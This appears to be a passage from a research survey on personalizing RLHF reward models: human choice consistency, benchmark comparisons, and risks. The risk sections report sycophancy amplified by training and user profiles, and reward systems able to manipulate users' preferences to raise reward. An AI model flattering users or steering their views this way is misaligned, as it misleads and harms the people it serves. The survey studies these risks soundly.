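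A model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate, because the model can always predict the answer a person is more likely to pick. Suppose a person picks the first answer with probability z every time they see a pair. They repeat their choice with probability z² + (1 − z)², while a model that always predicts the likelier answer is right with probability max(z, 1 − z). If z is 0.8 for every pair, the person repeats 68% of choices and the best model scores 80%. If the person is certain about 36% of pairs and guesses on the others, the repeat rate is again 68%, but the best model also scores 68%. The limit on accuracy for a repeat rate of 68% is therefore between 68% and 80%. For the clear preferences, it is between 74% and 85%.

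These limits are rough because the margin of error on 75 comparisons is about 11 points. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which probably counted as a failure to repeat their first answer.

People's ratings are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical prompts and answers more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). For the median participant, this share was 56%, so a few people must have supplied many of the consistent pairs. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

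Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person rated identical content inconsistently, and judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to form an opinion on the spot. For example, someone rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. A reward model trained on such ratings may personalize to noise. However, PRISM participants rated several answers side by side, so a score could also change because the competing answers were better or worse.

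A person's ratings and rankings can conflict even within one session. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had participants rate and rank four chatbots after talking to them. The highest-rated chatbot was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

### Changes in goals and tastes

People sometimes change their minds for reasons that a model could in principle learn. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 computer scientists which changes an AI research assistant should make to its reports, such as adding a section on datasets. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier questions. One had first wanted definitions of fall detection because they suited the intended audience, but rejected them the second time, when thinking of reading the report alone.

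Consistency here is the F1 score, averaged over accepted and rejected changes. People's new choices predicted their old ones with an average score of 0.672. GPT-5, given each person's earlier choices, averaged 0.664 on the same questions. Consistency varied widely between people, from 0.434 to 0.945. GPT-5 did better than the least consistent people's own later choices but much worse than the most consistent people's, so predictions for people with stable tastes can still improve.

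This study also gives good evidence that real people differ in ways a model can use. On its main test, GPT-5 scored 0.683 with the target user's own history. It scored 0.614 with examples from all users, and 0.600 when the number of those examples matched the user's history. With rules that users wrote to describe their ideal assistant, it scored only 0.603. Users accepted 85.7% of the new changes the assistant suggested based on their past choices, compared with 81.7% of those based on the question alone. That difference is borderline statistically significant.

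People's general preferences seem more stable than their individual choices. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 PRISM participants their own descriptions of a good chatbot, written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, 47% edited the text when given the option, and agreeing with one's own words is easier than making the same choice again.

### Disagreement and the amount of data

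Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets that differ in how much users disagree. One, P-SOUPS, comes from Jang and colleagues' work on opposing styles. Another, TL;DR, contains comparisons from the five workers who made the most.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 real | 8 simulated |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
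| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often a user agrees with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

Where users disagreed strongly, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%. On TL;DR, the only dataset with choices made by real people, they all performed about equally well, except for one that retrieved a user's past comparisons and put them in the prompt of a 7B model. That method performed close to chance on every dataset.

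A reward model with learned user embeddings, based on Li and colleagues' method, did best on all three. A separate reward model for each person came second, at most 6% behind. The separate models did this well only because each user supplied thousands of comparisons, far more than an ordinary user would. Two methods, including group preference optimization, failed to learn the opposing tastes in P-SOUPS no matter how many comparisons they had.

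The methods ranked differently for new users. Dong and colleagues gave each method 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from a new PersonalLLM user. Group preference optimization, which trains a small network to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, performed nearly as well as a separate model trained on that user's full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the uniform model. Average accuracy also hid large differences between methods for one simulated user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The uniform model predicted this user's preferences poorly, separate models predicted them well, and the model with user embeddings only partly succeeded.

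### Gains on simulated and real choices

For each method tested on PRISM or Chatbot Arena, the table shows the gain in percentage points over the uniform model in the same study. The simulated users come from UF-P-2 for PLUS and from PersonalLLM for the other methods.

| | Simulated users | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, original study | +6.9 | +10.0 | – |
| LoRe, re-run by Lee and colleagues | −1.9 | −0.5 | – |
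| Variational reward factorization | +4.6 | about +2 | – |
| PLUS, unseen users | +11.3 (types seen in training) | −3.2 | – |
| Meta reward modeling, same features | – | +0.7 | – |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | – | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| P-GenRM, one assessment | – | +2.0 | +5.5 |
| PerSPL | – | – | +2.9 |

No gain on PRISM exceeds about two points without extra computation at test time, except LoRe's original result, which two later studies failed to reproduce. Variational reward factorization gained about half as much on PRISM as on simulated users, and PLUS went from a large gain on simulated users to a loss on PRISM. Gains on Chatbot Arena are somewhat larger, but its test users are few and unusually active.

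Scarce data explains part of the difference. Even the 1,287 more active PRISM participants whom Cai and colleagues kept averaged only about six conversations. In the experiment by Ryan and colleagues, many users had too little data for a persona, so only 18% of the Chatbot Arena training examples and 59% of the PRISM ones included a SynthesizeMe prompt. The small gains in that experiment are therefore weak evidence of how much personas could help users with longer histories.

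Accuracy also depends on which pairs are used for testing. The P-GenRM paper (Zhang et al.) describes a version of PRISM that leaves out pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. This removes many of the choices that people would be least likely to repeat, so accuracy can go higher than on unfiltered choices.

If the limit for PRISM were also between 68% and 80%, a uniform model at 64% would be 4 to 16 points below it. A two-point gain would then be between an eighth and a half of the possible improvement. Some of that improvement doesn't depend on personal taste, because a better uniform model could also achieve it.

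### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the correct answer depends on what one person asked for. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, which pairs each question with a list of what its author wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The first counts as chosen and the second as rejected, so the test contains no actual choices by the people who asked. Ryan and colleagues' similarly named PersonalRewardBench is a different test, which consists of filtered choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

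Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and scored each from 1 to 5, and a sixth person checked the results. The model rewrote answers that the annotators found unsatisfactory. Chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on meeting the author's requirements, and rejected ones averaged about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored lower on helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, although Ma and colleagues say the two kinds of answer are equally good in general.

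The researchers tested 22 models: six reward models that output a number, 11 language models that write a judgment (including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1), and five reward models fine-tuned for personalization. Gemini 3 Flash got the best score, 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 72.4% on arts and entertainment and 75.5% on society and culture. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

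The general-purpose models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so the 75.94% does not measure personalization. They could beat chance because many personal requirements, such as practical advice, are things most people want. Gemini had also written the answers it was judging. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as how often words like "the" and "of" appeared, reached 61% to 65%, so a score in that range needn't reflect any understanding of the content. Gemini scored 98% to 99% when the prompt included the author's requirements.

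Information about the user was much less useful when the model had to infer the requirements. Adding a user's earlier questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely requirements recovered the loss and often produced a small gain. Among the fine-tuned models, a user summary helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8B network but in only 5 of 15 with a 3B network. A 3B Bradley-Terry model without the summary had the best fine-tuned results in all three subject areas.

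Ma and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for producing answers. They used the six numerical reward models to choose among 16 answers from a very small generator, and then to train that generator with reinforcement learning. A larger language model scored the resulting answers against each author's requirements. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.26 for choosing among answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, a random ranking would produce correlations at least this high between a quarter and a third of the time.

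The paper emphasizes another measure, on which the benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. This measure gives most of its weight to the top of the list, and the 7B version of InternLM2 came first in all three rankings. The 1.8B version came last on the benchmark but second in both practical tests. The reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for moving away from the original generator, and two of the six made it worse. The benchmark did better than PersonalRewardBench on every measure, but six models are too few to show that it can rank reward models reliably.

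### Do people prefer the personalized answers?

The most direct test on real people is Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X. It used the original PRISM ratings to train two copies of an 8B Llama model, one with Li and colleagues' personalized RLHF and one without user embeddings. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 participants talked to both copies, the original model, and a model with a description of the participant in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

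| | Favorite after the first reply |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with user embeddings | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

Participants rated the personalized model 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.3 points higher, so pooled training provides about three quarters of the gain. The fitted odds imply that people would choose the personalized model over the pooled one 53% of the time. In Li and colleagues' own test, which used GPT-4o as the judge and counted ties as wins, the figure had been 62% to 66%.

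The embeddings came from two-year-old ratings, and more recent choices might have worked better. Prompting did poorly largely because it produced shorter replies, which people liked less. That result also comes from small open models with simple prompts, so it may not apply to the best assistants.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real users did, but they identified the person's favorite in only 32.3% of trials. They ranked the model listed first as best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time, while real people only slightly preferred the model listed last. When the simulated users instead ranked transcripts of the real conversations, they identified the person's favorite in only 40.1% of trials and reversed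 the top two models, the comparison that matters most for personalization.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested personalization with memories, which are stored facts about the user. For each question, a model wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, the 87 participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. With instructions to use memories sparingly, the figures were 43.3% and 40.6%, and with instructions to use them whenever possible, they were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose questions where memories substantially changed the answer, so the effect on an average question is probably smaller.

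They also trained a reward model on these choices. It scores 12 differences between the two answers, three of them about the use of memories, and uses the same weights for everyone. It correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences from people outside the training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. Learning how people in general want an assistant to use personal information thus produced a larger gain here than personal weights did on PRISM.

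Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divided personalization into three steps, using 550 conversations by 50 real users. Language models first extracted facts about each user, and annotators judged whether the conversations supported them. A common error was overgeneralizing, such as concluding that someone who had asked for one translation was learning French. Annotators then marked which facts should affect the answer to a new question. They chose about 20%, while language models chose 40% to 60%. Finally, the models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had approved, and annotators judged 54.6% of these answers no better than a generic one.

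Zhang, Liu and August also trained small reward models on the annotators' ratings of the answers. The models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and the best language model judge reached about 0.37. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.325 with one another, so one annotator's ratings would have predicted another's hardly any better. The reward models had not necessarily reached the limit, because an average of three such annotators is more stable than one annotator's ratings, and a perfect model of what the three have in common could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with that average.

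The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so they may have disagreed partly because they made different guesses about what the user would want. They could tell when an answer used personal facts clumsily, but only the user could say whether it suited them.

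## Risks of personal rewards and the limits proposed for them

People approve of answers that suit them, but they sometimes approve of answers that mislead them or harm someone else. A reward model fitted to one user's choices learns to reward both kinds of answer. Researchers therefore disagree about how much a model's behavior should depend on the user and who should decide.

### The case for personal preferences

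Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones, within limits that apply to everyone. The argument starts from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into decisions. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always meet four conditions. The group's ranking must be consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. No single person may dictate the result. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how people order those two.

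The Borda count, which Bradley-Terry training on pooled preferences follows in theory, breaks the last condition. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 raters, B beats A by 140 points to 120. If answer C is removed, A beats B by 60 points to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

Gârbacea concedes that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, because the theorem concerns rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits continuous rewards to probabilistic choices. Gârbacea uses the theorem only to motivate the claim that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. That claim is reasonable, but it also applies to the limits proposed for personalization. A rule about which answers no user may receive is itself a collective decision, so personalization reduces the number of such decisions but doesn't eliminate them.

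The paper answers six objections. One is that pooled models already work well enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have had no personalized model to compare with, and that high average satisfaction hides the people pooled models serve badly. When people compared the two in PRISM-X, however, the fitted odds favored the personalized model only 53 to 47. Another objection is that a model for every user would cost too much, to which Gârbacea replies that small adapters are cheap and one GPU can serve thousands of them. A third is that improving reasoning and accuracy should come first. Gârbacea answers that this doesn't conflict with personalization, since an explanation at the wrong level fails its reader however capable the model is.

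Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea replies that tastes in style are fairly stable and that less stable preferences need better modeling. But no model can recover a preference that a person never had, and many of the inconsistent PRISM ratings seem to come from people who had no preference.

Critics also fear that if every user gets a different model, nobody can audit it or hold its developer to account. Gârbacea would let style and emphasis vary but keep accuracy and safety the same for all. The last objection is that detailed knowledge of a person makes manipulation easier. Gârbacea replies that serving everyone the majority's preferences is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. This reply uses "manipulation" too broadly and doesn't answer the objection, since a pooled model has no profile of one person's weaknesses to exploit.

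*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) pairs benefits with risks but does not rank them by likelihood or severity. A more useful model can make people dependent on it, and a more empathetic one can lead them to disclose too much. People whom the default model serves badly may also have to do the most work to correct it. The paper proposes three tiers of limits, in which no tier may permit what a higher one forbids. Laws rule out content such as incitement to genocide. Each provider then sets its own rules, so one may allow political jokes that another bans. Users control what remains, such as reading level and style.

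Gârbacea would limit personalization according to its effects. Under this scheme, style, tone and level of detail can vary freely because they mainly affect the user, but facts and content that harms others must not. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users need extra safeguards. But tone and facts are harder to separate than the scheme suggests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to be warm and empathetic agree with users more, whether or not the users are right.

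### Flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users when it shouldn't. Even a weak preference for agreement can produce this behavior. Suppose a user picks the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time, and the answers are otherwise equally good. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The best generator under the usual RLHF penalty, with β = 0.1, multiplies the base model's odds of agreeing by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the base model agreed half the time, the new one agrees about 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers.

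In theory, personalization makes sycophancy worse. When a reward model pools the choices of people with opposite opinions, their preferences for hearing their own opinion partly cancel out, which can't happen when the model learns from only one person's choices.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures, in three collections of human choices, how much people prefer answers that agree with the user. On Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other did in 28.4% of pairs and less in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap grew to 23 points on Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment people slightly preferred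 the answer that agreed less.

The same researchers trained a 3B language model on rewards from an automatic judge, which was told to favor either a quality such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers when the judge favored the quality and in 36.9% when it favored the opposite, and the gap grew steadily over 1,000 training steps. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to have this effect, while 20 random ones had effects in both directions. A user who consistently chooses supportive answers could bias a personal reward in a similar way.

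User profiles had the largest effect in the study. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different person's profile made little difference. Because the researchers tailored each message to the matching person, the increase may be larger than it would be for ordinary questions.

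Personal information can make a model more likely to give in to the user, but the effect varies with the model and its role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated user descriptions. The models became more emotionally supportive in both advice and moral judgments, but when giving personal advice they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In debates they became more open to the user's position, and in ten-round debates one model abandoned its own position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, except in Llama 4 Scout. It recommends that models recognize a user's political views and still introduce others. A model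 with stored memories can also confirm things the user never told it, which *OP-Bench* (2026) tests separately.

These experiments put personal details in the prompt or trained models on general qualities, so they don't show how much flattery a reward model fitted to one person's choices would add.

### Loss of safety

Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax", in which learning a user's taste damages a model's other abilities. They fine-tuned a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning on preference data. The table shows its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

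| | Before fine-tuning | One model per user | One model for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 92% | 82% | 70% |
| PersonalLLM | 92% | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR | 92% | 93% | 87% |

The personal models lost up to 10 points, but the pooled models lost more on every dataset. Reasoning on P-SOUPS also fell, from 84% to 77% with personal models and to 58% with the pooled one. The losses are therefore more likely to come from further training on choices that have little to do with safety than from personalization. The contradictory choices in P-SOUPS may have made the loss worse for the pooled model.

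The study measured reward models, not the answers of generators trained on them. Its detailed safety results cover only methods that retrain the network. With a method that freezes the network and fits a few weights, the model might lose less of what it had learned, but the method could still give a negative weight to a feature that makes answers safe.

### More of the same

A personal reward can perpetuate an early wrong guess about what a user prefers. Suppose a few choices lead a reward-feature model to put a high weight on detail. The service then offers only detailed answers, and a choice between two equally detailed answers gives no information about whether the user wants detail. If the weight is wrong, the user's choices can't correct it unless the service sometimes offers less detailed answers.

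Kirk and colleagues expect such loops to narrow what individuals read and, across many users, to polarize society. They base this on research into recommender systems and social media. Gârbacea thinks language models could have a stronger effect because they also analyze and summarize information. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility of echo chambers around single users. These arguments draw on related technologies and don't show how large the effect of a personalized reward model would be.

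Pooled models can also reduce variety. Gârbacea cites a finding that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Gârbacea proposes maximizing personal reward subject to a minimum level of diversity, and adds that many users would prefer to avoid filter bubbles and that a model could learn this preference too.

### Changing what people prefer

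A system whose reward depends on a user's reactions can increase that reward by changing the user. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyzes an algorithm that selects online posts to maximize clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the algorithm can get more clicks by making users more emotional. It has this incentive only if posts influence users' opinions and the changed opinions affect the reward. Developers can do little about the influence, so the paper proposes basing the reward on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which means the algorithm gains no reward by changing them.

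A generator trained against fixed personal weights already meets this condition. The incentive returns if a service keeps refitting the weights and trains the generator to maximize reward over many conversations. Fixed weights, however, go out of date as the user changes. Gârbacea also warns of value lock-in, where a system satisfies people's current preferences so well that they never consider others.

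This reasoning shows when an incentive exists, but it doesn't show that any personalized reward model has changed someone's taste. People can also use personal profiles to manipulate others deliberately, and Kirk and colleagues list fraud and political advertising among the dangers. According to *Beyond One-Way Influence*, personalized messages appear more persuasive than general ones in many areas, including health coaching and politics.

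### Keeping choices on the device

A rater ID links all of one person's choices, and personal weights summarize those choices. Both are data about a person, even without a name attached. Gârbacea notes that systems can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences.

Barreto and colleagues point out that a user's own device could fit that user's weights, since this takes little computing power. A server could then send several answers with their reward features, and the device could pick one without revealing the weights. But developers still need many people's choices to learn the features.

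*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* describes a way to learn from those choices without collecting them. The method adapts variational preference learning and repeats four steps.

1. The server sends the shared parameters to a sample of users' devices.
2. Each device trains on its own comparisons and estimates a mean and variance for its user's hidden vector of 32 numbers.
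3. The device returns its updated parameters with the mean and variance, and the server averages the parameters across devices.
4. In the next round, the server sends these means and variances to other devices. Each device combines them into a prior for its own user and learns which of the other users should count most.

To prevent posterior collapse, the server also groups users by their vectors, and an extra loss pulls each user's vector towards a typical vector for their group.

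Each participant's device keeps their choices but sends the server a vector that summarizes their taste. The server reuses this vector to train the generator, and other users' devices receive it too. Keeping the choices on the device therefore gives only limited protection against profiling, because a vector that predicts someone's choices well also reveals a lot about their tastes.

The paper doesn't compare the method with the same model trained on centrally collected choices, so it is unknown how much accuracy the method loses by keeping data on users' devices. With Gemma 2B, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's for helpfulness 73.2% of the time with 10 users and 60.2% with 100. For harmlessness, the figures were 96.3% and 92.5%. Each user had less data in the larger group, and a smaller share of users took part in each round, so the drop doesn't measure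 the loss from keeping data on devices. A federated method with one reward for everyone did worse with 100 users, at 41.2% for helpfulness and 75.3% for harmlessness.

The test simulated only two kinds of user, one with comparisons about helpfulness and the other with comparisons about harmlessness. This treats harmlessness as a matter of taste, which Gârbacea, as well as Kirk and colleagues, would partly rule out.

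### Building in limits

Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handmade features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. A developer could fix these features' weights so that users' choices can't change them. Suppose three answers have the following scores, and the safety score has a fixed weight of 3.

| | Personal reward | Safety score | Total reward | Safety score of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
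| Answer 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.6 | no |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 4.1 | yes |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | yes |

The least safe answer still ranks first because its personal reward outweighs the penalty. A safety weight of 6 would put answer 3 first, but answer 1 would rank first again if the user's personal weights doubled. Weights can grow when a model fits a few consistent choices, so a fixed feature also needs a cap on personal weights. Even then, a learned feature that tracks safety could receive a negative personal weight and cancel the fixed feature's effect.

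Two studies of reward models that score answers the same way for every user suggest that developers can find and adjust safety features. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, few of which are active at once. In *SAFER* (2025), multiplying one safety feature by five changed the scores of preferred answers in 20 ordinary chat pairs by only 0.02 on average. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) also reports that adjusting safety features left other scores largely unchanged. Neither result shows that the adjustment would still work in a reward model with weights set for each user.

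A threshold is stricter because the service removes every answer with a safety score below 0.5 before ranking the rest by personal reward. Answer 2 then wins no matter how large the personal weights are. Cai and colleagues propose a shared safety model that could do this filtering. The filter's mistakes matter more when a service generates many candidates. If 32 of 64 answers are unsafe and the filter independently misses 1% of unsafe answers, at least one gets through 28% of the time. A personal reward that favors unsafe answers would then select it.

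A threshold on factual accuracy would also stop a model from agreeing with a false claim, but it can't settle a contested moral question. It also can't prevent narrowing or gradual manipulation, because each answer may be acceptable on its own. Those risks require checks across many answers, such as a minimum level of variety. A fixed threshold may also suit some users badly. *First, do no harm* (2026), on media recommendations and suicide risk, cites a model in which fixed penalties on harmful content fail or even increase long-term harm as preferences change. The paper proposes adjusting rewards and penalties to each user's vulnerability, which requires even more sensitive data.

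Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct, delete and override what a system has learned about them. This helps with privacy and could reveal gradual changes in a person's profile. Users could do little with a list of 32 weights, so the profile would need to be a readable summary that the reward model follows. Editing is less useful against flattery, because people who enjoy agreement have little reason to remove that preference from their profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that services could address flattery by leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement, though a service would first have to recognize such questions.
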